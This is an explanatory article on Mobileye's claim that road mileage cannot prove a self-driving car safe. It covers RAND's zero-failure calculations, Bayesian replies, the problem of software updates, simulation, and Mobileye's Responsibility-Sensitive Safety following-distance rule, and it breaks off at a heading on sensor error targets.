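# Mobileye's argument that driving miles cannot prove a self-driving car safe

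## How many miles would prove a car safe: the question up to 2016

Mobileye is a Jerusalem company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems for carmakers. Its technology is in about 230 million cars, and it plans to launch its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027, according to Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, three Mobileye researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), argued that mileage-based validation could not show a self-driving car to be safe enough, since they estimated it would take some thirty billion miles of driving. Mileage-based validation means judging a self-driving car's safety by how many crashes, if any, it has over a measured distance or time on the road. Statisticians and software engineers had worked out most of the arithmetic against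 this method before Mobileye took up the argument.

Proving a car safe by counting miles is difficult partly because human drivers seldom kill anyone. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or one per about 92 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, used that figure in the best-known calculation of how many miles would be needed. The latest rates are similar, at 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

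When deaths are that rare, a short record without any can hardly be used to distinguish safe cars from dangerous ones. Google's early announcement *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* reported more than 300,000 miles of testing without an accident under computer control. If those cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have killed someone about once in nine million miles, and the chance of 300,000 miles without a death would still have been about 97%. For cars exactly as safe as human drivers, the chance is 99.7%.

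### The zero-failure test

To work out how long the clean record would have to be, suppose that failures occur independently at a constant rate r per mile. A failure can be a death, an injury or a crash, as long as the definition stays fixed. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − r, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is very nearly e^(−rn) when r is small.

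Now let r be the rate that the tester wants to rule out. If the car really fails at that rate or a higher one, the chance that it nevertheless completes n clean miles is at most e^(−rn). The tester picks n to make this chance small, say 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3/r.

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most r, a car must drive about 3/r miles without a failure, or three times the average distance between failures at that rate. If r is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance n is 275 million miles.

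Engineers often do the same calculation in hours, using the mean time between failures (MTBF). Supporting a claimed MTBF of 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a failure. An MTBF is meaningless unless "failure" is defined, because the same car can have a short MTBF for scraped bumpers and a very long one for deaths.

The required distance also depends heavily on the confidence level. At 99%, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6 and the distance to some 420 million miles. At 50%, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough. Four years earlier, Bryant Walker Smith had used the 99% level in *Driving at Perfection* (Smith 2012), written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He estimated that American motorists crashed one vehicle every 160,000 miles, and concluded that Google's cars would need to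 drive more than 725,000 miles without a crash to show that they crashed less often. For fatal crashes alone, he calculated 300 million miles. At the time, the cars had reportedly covered some 200,000 miles with occasional help from a safety driver and 1,000 miles without any.

Here, 95% confidence means that a car worse than the benchmark would fail the test at least 95 times in 100, not that a car which passed has a 95% probability of being safe. A good car could also easily fail. One exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 1 in 20 chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car would need to be about 4.3 times as safe to have an even chance of passing. If the tester decides in advance to allow one death, the required distance grows to about 435 million miles.

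### What RAND calculated

Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by imagining a fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would cover about 22 million miles a year. No known fleet was that large. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had been in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal.

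The zero-failure test gives only a lower bound, since real cars will crash. So the report also covers two harder tasks, which are to measure the car's own failure rate with some precision and to show that it beats human drivers by a stated margin. The table gives the results in millions of miles, all at 95% confidence, with the time that the imagined fleet would need in brackets:

| Task | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
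|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures on the way | 275 (12.5 years) | 3.9 (2 months) | 1.6 (1 month) |
| Measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8,800 (400 years) | 125 (5.7 years) | 51 (2.3 years) |
| Show a rate 20% lower than this, with 80% power | 11,000 (500 years) | 161 (7.3 years) | 65 (3 years) |

The figure of 8,800 million miles, or 8.8 billion, is calculated from the margin of error. After x failures, the margin of error on the estimated rate is about 1.96/√x of the rate itself, so a margin of 20% requires 96 failures. At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

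The last row adds power, the chance that a test detects a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock give two figures for a car 20% less deadly than human drivers. Five billion miles are enough for 95% confidence, but a test of that length has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. Over that distance, the car would kill about 99 people and human drivers about 124. For a car only 5% better, the distance is 215 billion miles, which would take the imagined fleet nearly 10,000 years to drive.

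Even these numbers are low, because the calculation treats the rate for human drivers as known and fixed, and allowing for uncertainty in that rate would require more miles. Drivers fail to report many injuries and crashes, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries. Developers would also need other methods, such as simulation, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies, and some uncertainty would remain even then. Paddock said more bluntly, in a company statement quoted by Fortune (2016), that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That is right for deaths but too sweeping for crashes, since 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough according to her own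 table, and she and Kalra thought it might be possible to assess crash rates through years of driving.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones criticised the size of the imagined fleet and called the 400 years "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher in London, replied that this changes the question, because the RAND report is about the evidence for letting a vehicle into mass operation, and a fleet of 100,000 cars is already mass operation (Strigini 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Similarly, an aviation regulator can see from the record that most large airliners turned out to be safe, but it must decide on a new type before that type has a record. The reply seems sound, though it narrows the RAND result to ruling out proof before release,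 which leaves room for proof afterwards.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, accepted the arithmetic but objected to the standard of proof. In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles to test a robocar* he argued that a car need not be proved better than human drivers before it goes out. Society licenses teenagers after a very basic test, knowing that they will drive worse than experienced adults, and takes the licence away if their record turns bad. A regulator could likewise allow a car that is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, and then watch it closely. Kalra and Paddock had noted that a rule of this kind, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, might need fewer miles.

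A looser rule does require fewer miles, though still many for deaths. If the rule allows a car to be up to 20% deadlier than human drivers, and the car is actually 20% less deadly, their formula gives about 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Most of the reduction in miles under Templeton's scheme comes from accepting some risk at the start, based on other tests.

### The older argument from aircraft software

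The reasoning goes back to a dispute about computers in airliners. Aviation rules required catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flying hours, a rate of 10^-9 per hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether anyone could demonstrate such a rate for a system that relies on complex software. They did not think the requirement absurd, since it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they doubted whether an engineer could ever know, before the aircraft entered service, that the software met the requirement.

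They use a Bayesian model, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If an observer with almost no prior belief watches the system run for T hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is T/(T + t). The odds of it lasting another T hours are therefore even. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first watch a billion failure-free hours, which would take a single machine about 114,000 years.

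An observer who is already confident before testing needs less of it, but then most of the final confidence comes from that prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered a milder target, a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and a test of a thousand hours without failure. In one of their examples, an observer who ends at 50% must have started at 45.8%, so the test added about four percentage points.

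Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, had reached a similar conclusion by a more conventional method in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They argued that software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out, because the situations that trigger its faults arrive unpredictably. They then considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

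Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12, which is far too low for this purpose. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helped, but in their judgement not enough to reach 10^-9.

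In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on what anyone can validate depends on the system and on the evidence that people can practically collect. They rejected the fixed numerical limit that later writers had often attributed to them. By then, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to whether those tests could be trusted.

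The problem is milder for cars if the aim is only to match human drivers. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, or about 270 times the aircraft figure.

### The same car on the same roads

All these calculations assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes while the miles accumulate. Strigini calls this invariance and grants that it is normally false for cars.

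The car changes whenever its maker updates the software. Much of the updating is to the driving policy, the part of the system that decides what the car does based on the sensor data. It may be too strict to restart the count from zero miles with each new version, because a new version mostly resembles the old one, and Templeton argued that the earlier miles still count for something. But nobody can tell from the mileage how much they count. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and they saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failure.

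A car's use also changes, and miles on quiet suburban roads are weak evidence of how safely it will drive in a city centre in the rain. This is why Smith asked for "representative" miles. The benchmark has to match the use as well, so a car that keeps to motorways needs a different one from a car that can drive anywhere. Kalra and Paddock had the second kind in mind, so they used the death rate for all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, on all American roads.

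Strigini nonetheless defends the idealised calculation as a check on overconfidence. A safety claim that fails even when every mile is assumed to be relevant will not do better in practice. But he thinks the RAND version leaves out the confidence that a car's makers already have from designing, analysing and testing it before it goes on the road. The important question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. In the aircraft case, he wrote, the operation possible before certification "added almost nothing".

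That makes the earlier confidence and the reasons for it especially important. Safety engineers set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test miles can be part of that evidence, but combining them with the rest is hard. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that most attempts to do so were informal and often unconvincing.

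## Mobileye's 2017 case against counting miles, and the replies to it

Mobileye's researchers accepted the arithmetic of the zero-failure test, but they set a target a thousand times stricter than human driving and argued that a developer must start counting miles again after every change to the software. Both additions make it harder to prove safety by counting miles, and most of the later dispute is about them.

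### Thirty billion miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that human driving causes one death per million hours, or 10^-6 per hour. They assumed that society would accept machines as drivers only if this rate fell a thousandfold, to 10^-9 per hour. The hours of driving needed to support such a claim grow with the inverse of the rate, so they arrived at 10^9 hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. RAND's imagined fleet of 100 cars would take almost 1,400 years to drive that far.

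They backed this up with a short proof, their Lemma 1. Suppose that a car has an accident with probability p in any given hour, where p is below 0.1, and that it drives for 1/p hours, which is long enough for one accident on average. If the hours are independent, the chance of no accident at all is (1 − p)^(1/p). For p in this range, 1 − p is at least e^(−2p), so

(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e^(−2) ≈ 0.135.

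The car therefore has at least a 13.5% chance of a clean record. This bound is loose, and for very small p the true chance is about e^(−1), or 37%. It follows (Corollary 1) that with only 1/p hours of driving, any fixed test procedure has a constant chance of failing to distinguish this car from one that never has accidents. That chance does not shrink as p gets smaller. In the paper's example, the target is 10^-9 per hour and the car manages only 10^-8, yet it may still have no accidents on record after 10^8 hours, or three billion miles.

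The proof correctly shows that 1/p hours are too few, but it does not establish how many would be enough, so the 30 billion miles do not follow from it. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure test takes about 3/p hours, or 90 billion miles for a rate of 10^-9. But testing would expose a car as bad as the one in the example much sooner. Such a car would have about one chance in 22,000 of driving 30 billion miles without an accident, and a test of nine billion miles would detect it 95% of the time. A tester needs the full 90 billion miles only to rule out cars that barely miss the target.

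Mobileye's starting rate of one death per million hours is also too high. At 30 miles per hour, it equals one death per 30 million miles, whereas Kalra and Paddock used one per 92 million. At their rate, a car would have to drive about 275 billion miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is a thousand times safer than human drivers.

The factor of 1,000 matters far more than either correction. Showing parity with human drivers at 95% confidence would take 90 million miles on Mobileye's figures and 275 million on RAND's. The authors gave the factor little support. They called it "reasonable to assume" and added in a footnote that air bags and aviation standards had inspired it (10^-9 is the probability that a wing spontaneously comes off an aircraft in mid-air). This analogy with other machines doesn't establish what road users would accept.

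They also set 10^-9 per hour as the target for deaths in the introduction, but applied the same number to accidents in the passage around the proof, which is a much harsher standard. At 30 miles per hour, RAND's rate for reported crashes is about 5.7 × 10^-5 per hour, so the car would have to crash some 57,000 times less often than human drivers do.

### The argument in public, and the charge of a straw man

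Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, presented the proposal in Seoul in October 2017. Intel, which had just bought the company, announced that he was offering the industry a way to prove that self-driving cars are safe. In the abstract of a 2018 keynote, *The Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Formal Model toward Safety Guarantees*, Shashua described the "prevailing common wisdom" as the belief that more mileage means a more mature system. He wanted to deal with planning errors entirely through a formal rule instead of by adding up miles.

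He made the case again in May 2018 at an Intel Capital conference in Palm Desert, California. According to The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018), he showed footage of a merge in Jerusalem where a lane runs out and a timid car would get stuck. He argued that self-driving cars must therefore be assertive, and that a maker can promise only that they will never cause an accident, not that they will never be in one. He then said that proving a car 1,000 times safer than a human driver would take 30 billion miles of driving.

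The reporter, whose notes garble the human death rate, called this a straw man, because nobody seemed to have said that cars must drive for a billion hours before going on sale. The objection is partly fair, since Kalra and Paddock had already concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe. But developers did offer their mileage as evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that Google cited 1.4 million miles of road testing in testimony to the US Congress. Rebutting that claim doesn't require the factor of 1,000, because the distance is less than even the 1.6 million crash-free miles that would show parity on reported crashes.

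The Register also worried that a car could be in any number of accidents so long as it did not "cause" them by its owner's definition. Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* reported that some people saw the presentation as an attempt to avoid liability. Shashua answered that he was trying to settle what safety means and whether a self-driving car can guarantee it. He told reporters that without such a model, autonomous cars would "remain a science project".

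The figure of 30 billion miles was soon repeated without the calculation that had produced it. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written at Intel, Weast (2020) set a goal of 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures. He wrote that driving that long at 30 miles per hour would take 30 billion miles and was "clearly infeasible", but 10 million hours at that speed is 300 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars running around the clock at RAND's average speed could drive that far in under a year and a half, though 95% confidence would take three times as long.

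Templeton's *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, written no later than July 2017, replies to popular readings of the RAND report, but it also applies to Mobileye's argument. He proposes releasing cars in stages. They start on test tracks, then drive on public roads with safety drivers and are tested in a very large number of simulated situations, and finally carry customers under close observation. If they have too many accidents, the operator keeps them off the roads where the fault occurs and brings back safety drivers until the fault is fixed.

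How well Templeton's plan works depends on whether the operator counts crashes or deaths. If a car crashed ten times as often as human drivers, the operator would have a 95% chance of noticing within about 160,000 miles. If it killed people ten times as often, it could take 27 million miles to have the same chance of noticing from deaths alone. The plan also judges cars against human drivers. A fleet that missed Mobileye's target by a factor of 100 would still be ten times safer than human drivers, and Templeton would leave it on the road. The two sides therefore disagree more about how safe the cars have to be than about statistics.

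### Giving credit for what engineers already know

The zero-failure test does not count the work engineers do before a car goes on the road. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) proposed a Bayesian plan for road testing that does. They represented belief about the rate of hazardous events with a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. Each observed event adds one to α, each unit of test distance adds one to β, and the manufacturer stops testing once the probability that the rate is acceptable is high enough. Earlier evidence sets the starting values of α and β, as if those events and miles had already been recorded.

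Hardly anyone can justify the exact shape of such a curve, and when a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on that shape. Zhao, Robu, Strigini and their co-authors avoided this problem with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the car already meets some engineering goal ε, and the lowest death rate that any car could achieve. They set this floor at 10^-15 deaths per mile, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. Infinitely many prior beliefs fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the car's safety after the test.

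If nobody dies during the test, that worst case is simple. The car either just meets the goal ε or is just worse than p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles, the odds that it is good enough are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

Zhao and colleagues let p be the human death rate and ε a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets this goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so the driving has only to double them, roughly, and 69 million miles without a death are enough. RAND's figure was 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. (Unlike RAND's, this 95% is the assessor's probability that the car is good enough.)

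If one death occurs, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles in total instead of 69 million, on the same assumptions. A classical test that allows one death requires 435 million. The formula's total rises so much because the most pessimistic assumption is now that a car which meets the goal has a death rate at the floor of 10^-15. A death in such a car is almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence of a bad car. If a good car were exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, the same formula would require about 500 million miles.

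The method does not make Mobileye's target of 10^-9 deaths per hour testable before release either. By the same formula, an assessor who is 90% sure that the car is ten times better than the target would still need about 25 billion miles at 30 miles per hour to confirm the target at 95% confidence, though that is well below 90 billion. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than the goal the assessor had a prior belief about.

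The amount of driving required therefore depends heavily on the 90% starting confidence. An assessor who began at 95% would need none. Zhao and colleagues hoped to get such confidence from simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without relying on machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. But they said nobody had yet solved the problem of justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people now want from self-driving cars. Like Mobileye, they wanted most of the assurance to come from sources other than road driving.

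### Does every software change restart the count?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that, for validation purposes, a change "even of a single line of code" creates a new system. They reasoned that other road users react to what the car does, so a recording made with the old software contains their reactions to the old driving policy. If the new version brakes earlier, the driver behind might have reacted differently, and the recording doesn't show how. Offline validation, which means testing software on recorded data, can work for the sensing system because what the cameras record depends little on the car's decisions. They concluded that each new version of the driving policy needs billions of fresh miles.

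This treats all the earlier miles as worthless, which is as extreme as counting them in full. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out what lies between. Their research had partial funding from an Intel institute for automated-vehicle safety. They supposed that an old version had driven the 69 million clean miles from the earlier example, and asked how many more a new version needs for the same claim of parity with human drivers. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

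| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred thus accounts for 19 million miles. In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the 69 million the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about it. The assessor strongly believed that the old version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

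Beyond some point, a longer clean record for the old version increases the miles that the new one needs. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, but it provides less and less evidence about a successor that might be worse.

The strict form of Mobileye's objection is wrong, but much of it still holds, because someone has to justify the 99%. Zhao and colleagues warned that a record of steady improvement cannot do this, since one update can make a car much worse and the trend will not show it until the next failure. They suggested regression tests, which check a new version against situations that earlier versions handled, along with verification of the learning process and accelerated testing in simulators.

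Others have stayed closer to Mobileye's view. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that strong prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount, but requires the test miles to be driven with the same version of the software.

In December 2025, the safety engineer Phil Koopman wrote on the System Safety mailing list that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the surroundings where the cars operate "potentially invalidates previous experience".

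Changes of surroundings are easier to handle, because the car stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) asked what a car's autumn and winter driving in a city proves about its safety in spring and summer. They counted scenarios instead of miles and assumed 90% confidence that the warmer months are no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure were worth about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helped less and less, because it could not remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. They left software updates to future work.

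*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives a mathematical version of Templeton's staged release, called confidence bootstrapping. An operator first commits only to a short period of driving for which the existing evidence gives enough confidence. Safe operation during that period then supports a longer or larger deployment. This limits the early risk, but somebody must still accept that risk before the car has been proven safe.

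### Easy miles, disengagements and scenario tests

Mobileye's researchers also objected to the measures developers used. A company can raise its raw mileage total quickly by driving on quiet roads, so the measure favors easy driving. Weast made the same complaint about claims of one or ten million miles, which give little information about when and where the cars drove.

Disengagements, the moments when a test car hands control to its safety driver or the driver takes over, happen much more often than crashes, which makes them much easier to count. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors considered them a poor proxy for safety, and on this point the statisticians agreed. Zhao and colleagues noted that a nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, while a dangerous moment that neither car nor driver notices isn't logged. As the automation improves, drivers may also pay less attention and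 intervene less often when they should. A company judged on disengagements also has a reason to reduce them in ways that don't make the car safer.

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues fitted several models of software improvement to 528 disengagements from 51 months of testing by Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. They estimated a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They recommended such forecasts for planning tests but rejected them as evidence that a car is safe enough.

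Scenario tests put the car through a fixed list of situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Mobileye objected that developers can overfit to the list, tuning a car until it passes without making it any better at other situations. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to use scenarios to find faults or to decide whether a car is ready for a supervised trial, which is roughly the role Templeton gave them.

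### Can a simulator supply the miles?

A simulator can rerun billions of miles after every update, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that showing a simulator to be faithful is as hard as validating the driving policy itself. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's accident rate to within 10^-9 per hour. The developer then changes the policy, and with probability 10^-8 the new one does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator could miss this despite its accuracy on the old policy, because the old policy never behaved that way and the simulator may not model how people react to it.

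The example shows that a simulator can match reality for one driving policy but not for the next. The objection holds for a claimed accident rate of 10^-9, but the example does not show that simulators are useless, or that every simulator is as hard to check as a car. A developer can compare simulated drivers with real ones in many situations, and can use the simulator to find faults even if nobody trusts its accident rate to nine decimal places.

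Accelerated testing reduces the simulated driving needed by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for their added frequency. If a reckless cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters on real roads and the tester makes it happen once in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is still right on average. In 2023, Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create such encounters and tested a real automated car against it on closed tracks. Their paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving.

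At the upper end of that range, 30 billion miles would shrink to 300,000. But the correction depends on knowing how often the cut-in happens in real traffic and how people respond to the car under test, and an error in either directly skews the estimated accident rate.

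## What Mobileye proposed instead: a formal driving rule and redundant sensing, 2017 to 2020

Mobileye proposed different evidence for the driving policy and the sensing system. Fixed rules limit what the driving policy may do, and a mathematical proof, rather than miles driven, shows that a car following them never causes a crash, provided that certain assumptions hold. Engineers test the sensing system offline, on recorded data, against a statistical error target. Machine learning still chooses among manoeuvres, but only for comfort and progress, so a poor choice should make the ride slower or rougher but not dangerous.

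### Keeping safety out of the learning

The split came a year before the argument about miles. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considered a car that learns by reinforcement, which means trying manoeuvres and receiving a numerical reward for each outcome. An ordinary manoeuvre earns between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average reward by only pr. Unless r is much larger than 1/p, the car may score better by overtaking recklessly and having an occasional accident.

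To keep accidents below one in a billion, r must therefore be well over a billion. But the variance of the reward is then about pr², which is larger than r, so the algorithm can hardly estimate the average reward it is meant to improve. It would also have to sample about 1/p drives, on average, to find one accident, so the rarity of accidents makes safety as hard to learn from experience as it is to test.

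Mobileye's researchers had a neural network learn only what they called Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes and, for each nearby car, whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear. A conventional optimisation program turned these into a path, subject to hard constraints such as staying on the road. The researchers tried this in a simulated double merge, where cars join from both sides and some have to cross over. They called the result a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment, because it relied on proprietary software and data.

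The 2016 constraints kept the car away from the predicted paths of other cars, but such predictions can be wrong. The 2017 proposal replaced the predictions with worst-case assumptions. Its learned part scores about 10,000 candidate manoeuvres of the kind a driving instructor might name, such as overtaking the car on the left. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) limits which of these the car may carry out.

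### The following-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is Mobileye's mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law. No rule can keep a car out of every crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it. RSS therefore requires the car to allow only for the worst behaviour by others that counts as reasonable. The model formalises five common-sense rules. The car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. It must also take care where its view is blocked, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

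For one car following another in a single lane, the rule is a minimum gap. Suppose that the front car, driving at speed u, brakes suddenly at up to B. The rear car, driving at speed v, needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and at worst it is still accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. The gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

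or zero if the result is negative.

For example, if two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² in that time, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes. Braking at 4 m/s², it then travels another 55.1 metres. The front car, assumed to brake at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

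If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 20 metres and the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 metres. A rear car that had kept a gap of 40.4 metres and braked at 4 m/s² would hit it at about 6 m/s, so the guarantee fails even though the rear car followed every rule. Under RSS the front car is responsible, because it braked harder than the limit allows.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over time that the rule prevents crashes as long as its assumptions hold. They call a situation dangerous when the gap is shorter than d. The rear car must then make the "proper response", which is to accelerate by no more than a during the response time and then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again. The proof starts at a moment when the gap is safe. The cars cannot collide unless the gap first becomes too short. If it does, the rear car begins its response with just enough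 room to stop. It leaves the dangerous period either with a safe gap or at a standstill, and the same argument then applies again.

A car in traffic applies this reasoning to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. Mobileye chose its definitions so that these limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, for example, the car might have to accelerate and brake at once.

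Mobileye extended the scheme to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and proved that there would be no collisions if everyone complied. When a view is blocked, however, two cars can crash without either being responsible. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary one, the car behind may not have room to stop, even though it kept a proper distance from the car it could see.

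### What the proof covers

A safety proof based on RSS need not cover the learned software. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes a design in which a monitor lets a complicated planner drive while the gap is safe, and gives control to a simple braking program when the gap is about to become too short. Only the monitor and the braking program need verifying, so a developer can retrain the planner without redoing the proof. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, proved that such designs are safe under stated assumptions. One of the designs falls back on a weaker guarantee when other cars break the assumption of constant speed. For the planner, this largely solves the problem Mobileye had raised of restarting the count of miles after every software change.

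But each kind of driving situation needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo notes that there are a huge number of such situations. Where no rule applies, the planner has to choose the best action it can without one. Mobileye acknowledged in its paper that the proof also leaves out broken hardware, software bugs and sensing mistakes. Missy Cummings, who ran a laboratory on humans and automation at Duke University, told EE Times that computer scientists and test engineers mean different things by proving safety. She doubted that bugs would be as rare as Mobileye hoped, citing the car industry's history of software recalls.

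A higher value for B means that fewer drivers will ever brake harder than the rule assumes, but the car must stay further back. If B is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example grows to 65.4 metres. Mobileye wanted regulators to settle such values, and in late 2019 a working group chaired by Intel began work on IEEE 2846, a standard for these assumptions. Recordings of ordinary traffic can help to measure how often real drivers exceed a given limit, which is easier than waiting to count deaths.

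### Ice, hills and worn brakes

The braking values also change with the road and the car. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), an Intel-funded study, examined these changes. The front car may have better tyres than its maker fitted, while the rear car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. A downhill slope reduces grip and pulls the car forward, and a bend uses up grip that the car needs for braking. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, with one braking on a cleared track through the snow and the other on the ice beside it.

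They calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph). It is 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car brakes at no more than 1 g. If the rear car might manage only 0.3 g, the gap grows to 100 metres. On ice, where braking might fall to 0.05 g, it is 695 metres, or 727 metres if there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake. Always allowing for the worst case would make a car useless on a dry summer road, but if it assumed good grip, its safety guarantee would fail on an icy hill.

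The study also found a case that the formula misses. Mobileye's proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car, so the two are closest either at the start or once they have stopped. If the rear car brakes harder, it can hit the front car while both are braking, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. In one such case, the original formula gives a minimum gap of zero and the corrected one gives 1.4 metres. The difference is small, but it is not unusual for a car to have better brakes than the one in front.

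Koopman and his co-authors suggest dividing the conditions in which a car may drive, its operational design domain (ODD), into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs. The proof holds within each region's own limits on grip, slope and braking. The car switches between regions based on its sensors, the map and the weather. On a bridge in near-freezing air, it would switch to the rules for ice before detecting any. If a ball rolled into the street, it would drive as though a child might follow.

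They admit that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", and to some extent it is, because the guarantee now depends on the car having picked the right region. But the car can keep a sensible distance on a dry road, and engineers get a definite worst case to test in each region. Somebody still has to show how rarely the car picks the wrong one. They left the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

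### An error target for the sensors

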